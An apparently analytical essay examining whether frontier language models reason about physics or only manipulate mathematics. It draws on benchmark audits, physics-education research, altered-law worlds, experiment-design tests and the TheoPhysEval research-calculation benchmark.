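If models were weak at physics but strong at mathematics, their remaining mistakes should mostly be physical. After the audit's corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still missed 45 questions in at least three of four attempts, and these provide some evidence. Of these, 19 are from HLE-Physics, six each from PHYBench, UGPhysics and CritPt, five from CMT-Benchmark and three from PRISM-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three common types of failure, with two examples of each, but don't count the questions of each type.

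**Answering a related question.** One HLE-Physics problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams from quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves, which sum to 192. Physicists normally divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so the model may have answered the question that usually comes up. In a PHYBench problem about sodium light passing through two slits, the model used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded. The physics was otherwise right in both cases.

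**Overlooking allowed cases.** A CMT-Benchmark question describes electrons that can hop between sites in a material, and includes a claim that the system is superconducting. The model accepted the claim in all four attempts. But the question allows the hopping strength to be zero, in which case the electrons can't move between sites and the material can't be a superconductor. In a CritPt challenge, the model treated certain quantities as real numbers when they could be complex, and so left out terms that can change the sign of the result.

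In an HLE-Physics problem about an exploding projectile, the model used a valid result outside its scope. Without air resistance, the fragments' centre of mass, which is their average position weighted by mass, continues along the projectile's original path after the explosion. The model applied this result to the places where the fragments land, although they may land at different times.

An example shows why the timing matters. A shell is flying horizontally at 20 metres per second, 20 metres above flat ground, when it bursts into two equal halves. One half gains 15 metres per second upwards and the other gains 15 metres per second downwards. Taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the unbroken shell would have landed two seconds later, 40 metres further on. The lower half lands after one second, 20 metres on, and the upper half after four seconds, 80 metres on. The midpoint of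 their landing places is 50 metres on, which is 10 metres beyond where the unbroken shell would have landed.

The centre-of-mass rule holds only while gravity is the sole outside force, so it no longer applies to the pair once the ground stops the lower half. A solver who knew where the lower half had landed and used the rule anyway would put the other half at 60 metres, 20 metres short of where it actually lands. If the explosion had pushed the halves apart horizontally, they would have landed at the same time and the rule would have worked.

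In the other example of this type, the model took a minus sign from a correct published paper about a related quantity and used it in a calculation where it didn't belong. It did this in three of four attempts.

None of these six examples is a slip in algebra, but only some are clearly failures of physical reasoning. Adding the wrong numbers is closer to careless reading, and a mathematician should also check special cases such as zero. The projectile is the best example of missing physical reasoning, because anyone who pictured one fragment on the ground and the other still in the air would see the problem.

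The examples may not be typical of all 45 questions. Some of the questions may also be faulty, since nobody reviewed at least seven of the 19 from HLE-Physics.

### The case that models have the mathematics without the physics

Older models' mistakes fit this description better. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues located the first mistake in solutions that seven models wrote to 50 PHYBench problems. They separated errors in manipulating existing equations from errors in understanding the situation or writing new equations from physical laws. Manipulation errors made up only about 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first mistakes, and between about 1% and 12% of the other models'. In one typical error, a model assumed angular momentum was conserved even though a magnetic field was exerting a torque.

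That was good evidence of uneven ability at the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol later answered about 90% of the sound PHYBench questions correctly, so any remaining gap must be mostly in work that such questions don't require.

Sous argues that a gap there is plausible because the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter, so even a model that could answer essentially any analytical question might struggle. He recalls the joke about a physicist who advises a dairy farm and begins by assuming a spherical cow. The skill lies in finding a simplification that discards almost everything except what matters.

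One of his examples is Robert Laughlin's work in 1983 on the fractional quantum Hall effect. In a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field, the sideways conductance can settle at a simple fraction, such as one third, of a standard unit. A direct calculation would have had to track a vast number of strongly interacting electrons, which no computer could do. Laughlin instead guessed a formula for the quantum state of all the electrons. For the one-third case, it contains a factor (z₁ − z₂)³ for every pair of electrons, where z₁ and z₂ are their positions. This factor is zero when two electrons meet, so it keeps them apart, as their repulsion should. It also changes sign when they swap places, as quantum mechanics requires for electrons.

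Sous's other example comes from Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher, who studied phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet. Just above the critical temperature, a magnet's response to a weak field grows as 1/tᵞ, where t is the distance from that temperature. The exponent γ is hard to calculate in three dimensions but equals 1 in four. Wilson and Fisher solved the problem in 4 − ε dimensions, treating ε as a small number, and then set ε = 1 to return to three, although no rule of algebra guarantees that the approximation works for ε that large. For the simplest kind of magnet, γ is 1 + ε/6 to a first approximation, which gives 1.17. The next term raises it to 1.24, very close to the accepted value.

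The physicist Matthew Schwartz, who guided a Claude model through a research calculation, similarly writes in Anthropic's *Vibe physics* that theoretical physics depends less on formal proof than on intuition and choosing the right approximations. If so, AI could take over most of the calculation while physicists still choose the research questions. Kagan-Kans (2026) also raises this possibility in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

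Ansari and colleagues compared mathematics and physics more directly by giving several open problems in theoretical physics to agents of a kind that had already succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress in physics. This could be because models have more mathematical than physical ability, or because the physics problems were harder. A mathematical proof also has a clear standard of success, so an agent can often tell whether it is making progress, while a physicist may have to judge whether an approximation is good enough.

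Laughlin, Wilson and Fisher are also a very high standard for judging a model's understanding. All three did some of the most original work in modern physics, and Laughlin and Wilson won Nobel Prizes for theirs. Most physicists never do comparable work, yet nobody concludes that they have only mathematical skill. The examples show that physics includes more than exam problems test, but a model could fall short of Laughlin and still understand a good deal of physics.

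### The case against a clean separation

A solver with only mathematical skill couldn't begin the rope problem. It could work out the angles from the tetrahedron, but it would need physics to know that the forces on a resting ball must balance and that the rope has to resist the outward push. A model that regularly gets such problems right must be able to choose suitable principles, which is physical reasoning. It might choose them by recalling memorised types of problem, as a student who has crammed does, but then it has memorised physics along with the mathematics.

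Even the steps that look mathematical can depend on physics. Redish and Kuo illustrate this with a metal plate whose temperature at the point (x, y) is T(x, y) = k(x² + y²), where k is a constant, and ask what T(r, θ) is. Physicists tend to answer kr², because they take r and θ to be the polar coordinates of the same point, so x² + y² = r². A mathematician may answer k(r² + θ²), because T squares its two inputs, adds them and multiplies the sum by k. A physicist would object that a squared length and a squared angle have different units and can't be added.

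Redish and Kuo admit they exaggerate the contrast, and *Students' Experience of Cultural Differences Between Mathematics and Physics* (2024) calls the example anecdotal. Still, the example shows that people can read the same symbols in two ways. The physicist's reading depends on what the symbols stand for, which is what Redish and Kuo mean by "we use physics in doing math".

Students make mistakes when they treat a physics equation as only mathematics. Redish described to one of his classes a small charge q that is acted on by a force F, so the electric field at that point is E = F/q. He asked what the field would be if a charge of −3q replaced q. More than half of nearly 200 students chose −E/3, which is what the equation gives if F stays the same. But F is the force on whichever charge is there, so it becomes −3F, and the field remains E.

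In another class, he described light that fails to knock electrons out of a metal and asked what would happen with a longer wavelength. Photons of longer wavelength carry less energy, so still no electrons should come out. Nearly a quarter of the students said some would. They used Einstein's equation eV₀ = hf − Φ, in which hf is the energy of a photon and Φ is the energy needed to free an electron. They reasoned that if hf − Φ had been zero, changing the wavelength would make it nonzero, so electrons would escape. But a longer wavelength would make hf − Φ negative, and the equation applies only when it is positive. Textbooks rarely state this condition because physicists supply it from their picture of what is happening.

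These examples support both sides. The students' algebra was fine, so a person can manipulate equations without thinking about what they mean. But using each equation correctly depended on a physical condition that the symbols didn't show. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol had the rule for the exploding projectile but missed the condition.

Many of the students who got the electric-field question wrong could still recite that the field doesn't depend on the test charge. Eichenlaub and Redish suggest that they treated the question as a calculation and never used what they knew. GPT-5 did something comparable at its lowest reasoning setting, when it could work with the idea of a hollow basketball but rarely came up with it. Such failures are better described as unused physical knowledge than as mathematics without physics.

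### How experts read meaning into equations

Research on physics education describes how students can combine equations with physical ideas. The education researcher Bruce Sherin watched pairs of students work on problems and identified 21 *symbolic forms*, each joining a simple idea to a pattern of symbols. Eichenlaub and Redish give the example of a ball falling through air at a constant speed. The students knew that gravity and air resistance must balance, so they looked for an equation of the form □ = □, with terms for gravity on one side and air resistance on the other.

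Students also used symbolic forms to interpret results. After finding that the ball's final speed was v = mg/k, where k describes the air resistance, several noticed that the mass m was in the numerator and concluded that a heavier ball falls faster. That reasoning is hard to classify as either algebra or physics.

Kuo, Hull and colleagues (2011), in *How students blend conceptual and formal mathematical reasoning in solving physics problems*, found similar reasoning in the middle of calculations. In interviews, they gave 13 engineering students a problem in which someone on a fourth-floor balcony throws one ball down at 2 metres per second and drops another at the same moment. The students had to say whether the balls' speeds after five seconds would differ by more than, less than or exactly 2 metres per second, ignoring air resistance.

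A student the team calls Alex used the equation v = v₀ + at for each ball, got 52 and 50 metres per second, and subtracted. When the interviewer asked whether someone could answer without the numbers, she tried to explain why, lost confidence and decided you would need to calculate "to be sure". Another student, Pat, reasoned that both balls speed up at the same rate, so the difference between their speeds stays the same, and he didn't calculate either speed. Asked to explain the equation, Alex described it as a way to find one quantity from the others, while Pat described a ball that starts with some speed and then gains more.

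Kuo and colleagues regard Pat's approach as closer to an expert's, because he used the meaning of the equation to avoid most of the calculation. Of the other 11 students, three found a similar shortcut, seven didn't, and one case was unclear. The sample is far too small to show how common such reasoning is, but it does show that the usual description is incomplete, because it puts physics before and after the algebra but not during it.

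Checks on a result are just as hard to classify. Qiu and colleagues asked models to continue partial solutions that contained deliberate errors. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 98% of the time when the partial solution was correct, 64% when an error made the units inconsistent and 39% when the error was a wrong sign. The team concludes that the model relied on formal checks, such as comparing units and trying extreme cases, and calls this "pseudo-genuine" reasoning. Eichenlaub and Redish, however, teach students these same checks because physicists use them to connect equations with the world. Imagining a huge top ball in the rope problem is one such check, and it counts as physical reasoning only if the solver pictures the ball rather than just taking a limit of the formula.

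Sous's examples also combine mathematics with physical reasoning. Laughlin expressed his idea about how electrons avoid one another as a formula, and used the mathematics of sign changes to narrow down the possibilities. Wilson and Fisher treated dimension as a continuous number, which makes sense only in mathematics. Their achievements are evidence of a rare ability to choose good mathematics for a physical purpose, rather than of physical insight in place of mathematical skill.

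If experts' mathematical and physical reasoning can't be cleanly separated, there is little reason to expect that a model's can be. A model might still rely on formal rules far more than a physicist does, and a correct answer, or even a good explanation, may not show whether it does. Kuo and colleagues faced this problem with Pat, who might have been applying a rule from algebra that two quantities with the same rate of change keep the same difference. They needed his separate explanation of the equation to argue that he was thinking about moving balls.

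Adding air resistance to the problem could have tested this further. The faster ball would meet more drag and gain less speed, so the difference of 2 metres per second would shrink as both balls approached the same final speed. A solver who was picturing the fall should see this without a new calculation, while one who had only learned the rule about equal rates might still answer 2.

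## Tests with changed laws, altered problems and experiments to design

Several research teams have built tests on the same idea as adding air resistance to the problem of the two falling balls. They change a problem so that the familiar method gives a wrong answer, or withhold information that the solver has to find.

### A world in which force sets speed

A model may answer a question about ordinary physics correctly from memory. If researchers invent a world with different laws, no textbook contains the answers, and a model that falls back on ordinary physics will often be wrong in a recognisable way.

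Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were three worlds, and each model went through each world five times, which makes 15 runs per world. A run had four stages:

1. *Induction*: the model reads 10 to 12 everyday observations and proposes rules that explain them.
2. *Formulation*: it rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them.
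3. *Prediction*: it uses the rewritten rules to answer five questions about new situations.
4. *Review*: it looks for mistakes in its own earlier answers.

Each stage was a fresh conversation. The model saw what it had written before, but none of the reasoning behind it.

The simplest world replaces Newton's second law, F = ma, with F = mv, so force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration. The models read descriptions of how objects behave in this world, but Zhang never told them the law. They read, for example, that a block moves exactly twice as fast when pulled twice as hard, that a block twice as heavy moves half as fast under the same pull, and that a block stops the instant the pull ends.

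Suppose a light block and one twice as heavy get the same steady push over the same distance. Under the altered law F = mv, the heavy block moves at half the speed of the light one, so it takes twice as long. In ordinary physics, it has half the acceleration. The time to cover a distance d from rest is √(2d/a), so the heavy block takes √2, or about 1.41, times as long. The light block finishes first under both laws, so only the ratio of their times shows which law the solver used.

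| Question | Answer under F = mv | Answer under F = ma |
|---|---|---|
| How far does a steadily pushed block get in 20 seconds, compared with 10? | Twice as far | Four times as far |
| How long is the fall from a tower twice as tall? | Twice as long | 1.41 times as long |
| How long does the heavier block take in the race? | Twice as long | 1.41 times as long |
| Where does a ball thrown off a cliff land? | Directly below the point of release | Some way out from the cliff |
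| What happens when one side in a tug-of-war lets go? | The block moves at full pace at once | The block gradually speeds up |

The model got all five predictions right in 14 of the 15 runs. This is good evidence that these models can reason from an unfamiliar law, at least when the law is nearly explicit in the observations.

Only six of the runs passed overall, because the marking covered much more than the predictions. GPT-5.5 had correct rules and predictions every time but failed three runs because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. Nine runs passed on the physics alone. Zhang reports that Gemini brought F = ma back into its rules in four of its five runs. Yet in three of those four it made every prediction correctly from its own rewritten rules, which would hardly be possible if they had really contained F = ma. Some of these failures may have been due to wording, because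 the marking scheme banned words such as "friction" and "acceleration" even in a sentence saying that the world had no such thing.

The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Six of 15 runs passed here too. Models have learned this theory well, but nearly always as an example of a mistake, so this world partly tests whether they can set aside the correction. Some of the required answers can't be worked out from the observations. One question is about what a feather does in a chamber without air, and the reference answer is that such a chamber can't exist, but none of the 12 observations mentions a vacuum. A solver who remembered that Aristotle rejected the vacuum would have an advantage, which the design was meant to prevent.

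### Right direction, wrong size

In the third and hardest world, which Zhang calls Decay World, every directly measured quantity loses 1% of its value each second, without friction or any other cause. The swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds, and water in a sealed, insulated cup cools from 353 kelvin to 319 in 10 seconds. Both changes match the 1% rate, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37 and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. The model has to identify that the same rate applies to motion, heat, rotation and orbits.

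No run passed. The prediction stage included four numerical questions per run, for 60 answers in all. Of these, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size.

According to Zhang, the typical mistake was to assume that the 1% decay applied to energy, and then to calculate the measured quantity from the energy. For a pendulum released at 10°, the correct Decay World answer after 30 seconds is 10 × 0.99³⁰, or 7.4°. A pendulum's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy lost 1% a second, the swing would lose only about half a percent a second, and the answer would be 8.6°.

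This pattern fits poorly with the idea that models calculate without concepts. Such a model should be good at calculating numbers from a stated rule and poor at predicting what will happen in general, but these models did the reverse. Their mistake also came from a physical concept. They used energy to link a swinging weight to a cooling cup, as a trained physicist would, but that idea didn't apply under the test's changed laws.

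I don't think getting the direction right 60 times out of 60 is much evidence of qualitative insight, though, because every answer is "less". Nine of the ten observations describe things slowing, shrinking, cooling or falling short, so anyone who had read them would predict a decline. A better test would include quantities that rise.

The wrong sizes are also hard to interpret. Only three of the 15 runs reached the prediction stage with rules that had passed both earlier stages, so some models may have calculated correctly from a bad rule. At least one of the numerical questions also has another defensible answer. A marble orbits a heavy sphere at a radius of 1 metre, and the reference answer is that the radius shrinks by 1% a second, to 0.55 metres after a minute. The observations give no rate for orbits, but they include a freely moving sphere losing speed. If the 1% decay applies to the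 marble's motion instead of its radius, and gravity works normally, its angular momentum falls by 1% a second. The radius of a circular orbit is proportional to the square of the angular momentum, so the radius would shrink by about 2% a second, to 0.30 metres after a minute. Under normal gravity a marble in a smaller orbit also moves faster, so its radius and speed can't both decline, regardless of the rule about measured quantities.

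The score of zero partly reflects all-or-nothing marking. A model that gets each numerical answer right 62% of the time, independently, would get all four right only about 14% of the time, or in about two runs out of 15, even if its rules were perfect. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical answers had the right direction and the wrong size, so the only evidence for this pattern comes from Decay World.

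The samples are too small to rank the models or the worlds. Six passes in 15 runs are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%. The marking adds more doubt. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, marked every answer, and in each world they disagreed often enough to trigger a human check of the disputed cases. The human verdict matched the OpenAI judge in 14 of 17 disputes for Aristotle's world, but the Anthropic judge in 10 of 12 for F = mv. Nobody checked the verdicts on which both judges agreed. Zhang, the study's only author, devised both the worlds and the marking criteria, but fixed the criteria before collecting any data and published all the replies, so others can mark them again.

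Results were more uniform in the fourth stage, in which the model reviewed its earlier answers. In 30 of the 45 runs, the model had made a mistake in one of the first three stages, and in 22 of those 30 its review reported no mistake. Checking one's own work is part of understanding it, but this stage tested that only partly because the model received its earlier answers without the original observations. It could find contradictions between the rules and the predictions, but couldn't check whether the rules fit the observations.

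### Finding a law by experiment

Zhang's models only read about their worlds, but in law-discovery tests a model runs experiments and must find the formula behind the results. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 known laws to make 108 new ones, for instance by changing an exponent. If the force between two masses fell with the cube of the distance, doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model picks the inputs, sees the output and tries again. In harder versions, the altered law is one part of a larger system, and the model is given the other equations and must use them to work back to the altered law.

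GPT-5 found the right formula in 75.9% of its attempts overall, but in only 40.3% of those involving the hardest laws in the most complex systems. GPT-4.1 found it in 5.8% overall. A language model graded this test too, but it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time, probably because comparing two formulas is much easier than judging an explanation. These scores are from 2025, and current models may well do better. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* still used the test in 2026.

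A correct formula is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a program could find many simple laws by varying one input at a time and fitting exponents, without any concept of force. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models a code tool. It helped the weaker models but could hurt the stronger ones, which started fitting formulas before they had explored enough.

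*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires an explanation as well as a formula. Its 22 simulated worlds have features such as invisible particles and forces that change with time. The model places test particles, watches how they move, then submits a short account of the physics and a program that predicts the particles' paths. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for the explanation, which another model marks against an expert's list of points.

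| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | Typical prediction error | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.002 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers, while Claude keeps revising its idea of how the world works. The models' explanation scores differ by much less than the margin of error, so the evidence for this view comes more from how the models changed with more rounds of experiments. Claude's explanations kept improving, while GPT-5.5's hardly changed after the fourth round even though its predictions did. A Claude model marked the explanations, but simple favouritism is unlikely because it rated GPT-5.5's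 higher when both models had only a few rounds.

If that reading is right, GPT-5.5 in these worlds was closer to the network that predicted planetary orbits without Newton's law, and did the opposite of what models did in Decay World. Whether these models are better at predicting or explaining depends on the task, so neither "calculation without concepts" nor its reverse describes them in general.

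### New numbers for old problems

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary laws and changes the question. A model that has memorised an exercise's solution should do worse when the numbers change. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 problems with a program that replaces the numbers and recalculates the answers. All the models tested scored lower on the altered versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 79% to 51%, GPT-4o from 59% to 39%, and the average drop was 22.5 percentage points. The team concluded that the models relied on memorisation.

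The scoring rule offers a simpler explanation. A model got credit for an altered problem only if it solved every version, and the released test has three versions of each. Suppose o3 had a 79% chance of solving any version, familiar or not, and made its mistakes at random. It would solve all three 49% of the time (0.79³), which is almost exactly its score. Real mistakes tend to cluster on hard problems, so the scoring rule alone would cause a smaller drop, and memorisation could explain part of the actual one. The average score per version would settle the question. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the result is out of date.

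Changing the numbers also leaves the physics the same in most problems, but it matters more if the change crosses a threshold. A block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 stays put on a slope of 20°, because tan 20° is only 0.36, but it slides on a slope of 35°, where the tangent is 0.70. A solver who has learned to write down the equation for a sliding block would get the 35° version right and the 20° version wrong.

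In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the atomic positions in 27 real molecules, each twisted into 30 shapes, and asked them to rank the shapes by stability. Chemists use the rule of thumb that a hydrogen bond, a weak attraction between a hydrogen atom and certain other atoms, usually makes a shape more stable. In 715 of 805 pairs of shapes with different numbers of hydrogen bonds (89%), the shape with more bonds was more stable.

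The best models ranked those 715 pairs almost perfectly but did far worse than guessing on the 90 exceptions. On the exceptions, GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is random and −1 is exactly backwards, which means it ordered only about 14% of the pairs correctly. It seems to have relied only on counting hydrogen bonds. That method would score 89% on an exam made up of all 805 pairs with different numbers of hydrogen bonds.

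However, GPT-6 Astra wasn't relying only on the rule. In 2,997 other pairs, both shapes had the same number of hydrogen bonds, so counting them was useless, yet the model did about as well as a standard approximate method for calculating molecular energies. That method was close to random on the 90 exceptions, so they aren't hard only for language models. The model appears to have learned a good deal of molecular physics, but a strong rule appears to override it.

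### Missing and contradictory information

Removing a necessary quantity from a problem tests whether a solver notices that information is missing, which changing the numbers can't test. If the question about three hanging balls omitted the length of the strings, a solver who set up the equations would find an unknown that the given information couldn't determine, but one who followed a familiar pattern might assume a typical length and give an answer anyway.

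The opposite change, adding irrelevant information, caused large failures in older models. Zhang's parallel-worlds paper cites GSM-NoOp, a 2024 set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant statements added, on which accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points in the worst case. Current models may not be affected as much.

Most of the evidence on how models handle ill-posed physics questions comes from accidental faults in benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly refused to calculate an electron's travel time without a distance or a speed, and was marked wrong. But GPT-5.2 asked for speeds it didn't need in the problem about the drone over the river. A fair test would have to mix complete and incomplete problems, or a model that always said information was missing would get full marks. It would also have to give credit for naming the missing quantity, which a grader that checks only for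 a number can't do.

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) puts models inside a physics simulator, and one of its questions contradicts the simulator. The question asks for the rotational energy of a disk with a mass of 2 kilograms, a radius of 0.5 metres and a spin of 10 radians per second. The formula ¼mr²ω² gives 12.5 joules. But when GPT-5.5 looked up the disk in the simulator, the disk's mass was 3.14 kilograms. The model detected the conflict, used the simulator's mass and answered 19.6 joules, which the grader marked wrong. The best reply would have pointed out the contradiction and given both energies.

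### Choosing what to measure

In PhysMent, a model has to obtain the quantities it needs to solve a problem, whereas an exam question supplies them and usually no others. The model has 26 tools for actions such as pushing or moving objects, letting time pass, and reading positions or speeds, and it has between 5 and 20 turns before it must answer. The 105 scenes cover undergraduate mechanics. One task is to find out which of several spheres is hollow by watching them roll.

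Seven models scored between 25% and 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.5% with five turns and 67% with 20, while GPT-5.5 scored about 50% however many turns it had.

In one test of experiment design, a DeepSeek model had to find the friction coefficient between a block and a ramp. The standard method is to tilt the ramp until the block just begins to slide. At that angle θ, the pull down the slope, mg sin θ, equals the maximum friction, μmg cos θ, so μ is tan θ. The model instead measured the ramp's existing angle, took its tangent and answered 0.24 after two of its five turns. It had the right formula but never looked for the angle at which the formula holds. A block at rest on a ramp shows only that μ is at least tan θ. A written exam question that gives the critical angle would not reveal this gap.

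Chan and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they answer too early, explore inefficiently or use the simulator's feedback inconsistently, rather than because they lack concepts. However, the scenes are too unreliable to support a firm conclusion. Of the six failures the team describes in detail, the friction case is the clearest example of this. In another, the model correctly names the rope with the higher tension, as the question asks, but the answer key gives the number of the weight hanging from it. In a third, the task is to say how a spinning platform changes speed, but the key gives the number of an object. In a fourth, the model's answer for the period of a pendulum is within the test's margin of error but is still counted as a failure.

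The scores also vary in ways that difficulty doesn't easily explain. Claude Opus 4.7 got 25% on the easiest group of scenes and 72% on a group that requires several concepts and many steps. Either many of the easy scenes are flawed, or the model has a very odd set of abilities. The audits of CritPt and the other benchmarks make the first explanation easier to believe.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the set question that PhysMent still provides. They put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. One physical law was unusual in 14 of the 15 scenes, but the models were not told that this was possible.

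In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour whenever they collided. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping from one colour to the other. GPT-6 Astra proposed colliding two red balls, which would both stay red if they swapped colours but both turn blue if they flipped. The balls stayed red, which ruled out flipping. Choosing an experiment for which two theories predict different results is one of the most useful things a physicist does, and closed-ended questions don't test this skill.

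Such successes were rare. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. To count as a discovery, a law had to be correct and properly supported by the model's own experiments. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law almost as often as GPT-6 Astra (in 16.7% of runs, against 19.0%), but the judge never found its evidence sufficient. The judge was another OpenAI model, which is a reason to have humans mark the runs before concluding that only GPT-6 Astra can do this.

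GPT-6 Astra's rate rose only to 28.6% when it was told to look for an altered law and given a clue about the scene, so failing to notice that something was odd can't be its only problem. Allowing it 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on the scene with ordinary physics, because they claimed a strange law that wasn't there or gave an explanation the experiments didn't support. One model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

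### Understanding or resistance to habit

Someone could understand ordinary physics very well and still do badly in an invented world. A physicist who has spent years learning to think in terms of energy might do so by mistake in Decay World, just as the models did. A beginner might find the F = mv world natural, since many students already believe that things move only while something pushes them. On this view, changed-law tests measure how easily a solver can suppress a habit.

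Neither Zhang nor Chan and colleagues tested students or physicists, so we can't tell whether a person would get the size wrong less often than 23 times out of 60.

The tests disagree about whether a model should trust strange observations over textbook physics. In one PhysMent scene, a mistake in the simulator's settings made a low-friction block travel 0.1 metres and a high-friction block travel 4 metres after the same push. A Kimi model remarked that this was the wrong way round, reported what it had observed, and lost the mark. In Zhang's worlds, models pass by trusting what they observe. A good physicist would suspect the apparatus first, repeat the measurement, and change her mind about friction only if the result held up.

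Still, I don't think the objection fully succeeds. Knowing why a rule holds includes knowing when it doesn't, and a solver who can't set a rule aside when the conditions change may never have known what the rule depended on. The hydrogen-bond result is important here because it involves real molecules rather than an invented world, and the models followed the rule even though it fails for physical reasons.

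Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same task in three forms: with the ordinary law, with an altered law, and with an altered law whose quantities have neutral names that don't suggest force or mass. If the model failed only the second, its trouble would be the habit of applying the ordinary law, whereas failing all three would mean it had trouble with the task itself. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) already provides part of this test, with a set of simulated experiments in which the tester controls how much prior knowledge the model can use.

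## Near-perfect scores on unpublished research calculations

Besides inventing worlds, researchers can give a model problems it can't have seen by asking physicists for results they have worked out but never published. In spring 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading model one such problem of his own. According to Kagan-Kans, the model got it wrong but came closer than Raju expected, so he and a colleague began asking other specialists for theirs. The result was TheoPhysEval, released in October 2026. By then GPT-6 Astra could solve 49 of its 50 problems.

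### What the specialists contributed

Chandra and colleagues, who created the test, asked for problems connected to current research, with answers that are easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They wanted the hardest problems each contributor could supply, but they didn't remove those that AI could already solve. Removing such problems tends to leave hard tests with many faulty questions.

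A typical problem takes a world expert up to a day, and a specialist in a neighbouring field much longer. The topics range from quantum fields and black holes to glass, air flowing over a plate, and viruses competing for bacteria. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. The set isn't a balanced sample of physics, though. The organisers recruited people they knew, and some fields produce hard calculations with checkable answers more readily than others. The set contains no experimental work. It also lacks important open problems, because the team advised contributors to publish solutions to those instead.

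### The black-hole problem, step by step

One of the problems, the black-hole calculation moved from five spacetime dimensions to four, is to find the *Page time*. This is the moment when the entropy of the radiation a black hole gives off stops rising. The entropy measures how strongly the radiation is entangled with the remaining black hole. It rises at first, but it can't rise forever if black holes preserve information.

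In this setting, the entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that meets certain conditions. There are two candidates. One stretches from one side of the black hole's horizon to the other, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane, a kind of wall at the edge of the space, and its area stays fixed. The smaller area determines the entropy, so the Page time comes when the growing area reaches the fixed one.

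The question takes two sentences and explains none of this. A solver has to:

1. work out which calculation the question means, and find or recall the five-dimensional version;
2. rewrite its equations for four dimensions;
3. solve them by computer;
4. compare the two areas and find the time at which they are equal.

The third step is awkward because some terms in the equations become infinite at the end points, so the solver needs a series approximation near them. The usual method for the rest is shooting, in which the solver guesses an unknown starting value, follows the solution to the other end, checks how far it misses the required condition there, and adjusts the guess.

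Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both solved the problem, with and without web access, but weaker agents failed. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used formulas from the published paper without adapting them to four dimensions. Without web access, both of them and a DeepSeek agent calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces, which would be right in a spacetime with one fewer dimension. Copying the nearest known calculation therefore gives a wrong number, so a right answer is fair evidence that an agent adapted the method.

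### How the agents scored

Each agent got one prompt per problem, with no hints, and most problems had a limit of eight hours.

| Agent's model | Solved with web access | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web access, Astra's attempts cost an average of $2.33 each.

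With only one run per condition, a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. The test also doesn't establish that Astra is better than Opus. With web access, Astra solved every problem Opus did and three more, but if the two models were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that three problems solved by only one of them would all go to the same model.

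Losing web access made little difference to most agents, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers. One question uses a particular paper's notation without explaining it. Chandra and colleagues think no person could attempt it without reading that paper, but Astra and Opus solved it offline. The team concludes that these models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

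Web access sometimes led to mistakes. In a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, Opus used starting conditions from a related paper instead of the ones the question specified, a mistake it didn't make offline. GPT-5.6 Sol's borrowed minus sign in the Yale audit was a similar error.

### Mistakes in the experts' answers

Astra's score was initially in the high eighties. When the team gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its answer was that the experts had made the errors. Several contributors rechecked their work and found subtle mistakes deep in their calculations. After they corrected these, the score rose to 98%, according to a post by Raju reproduced in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). The increase corresponds to about five problems.

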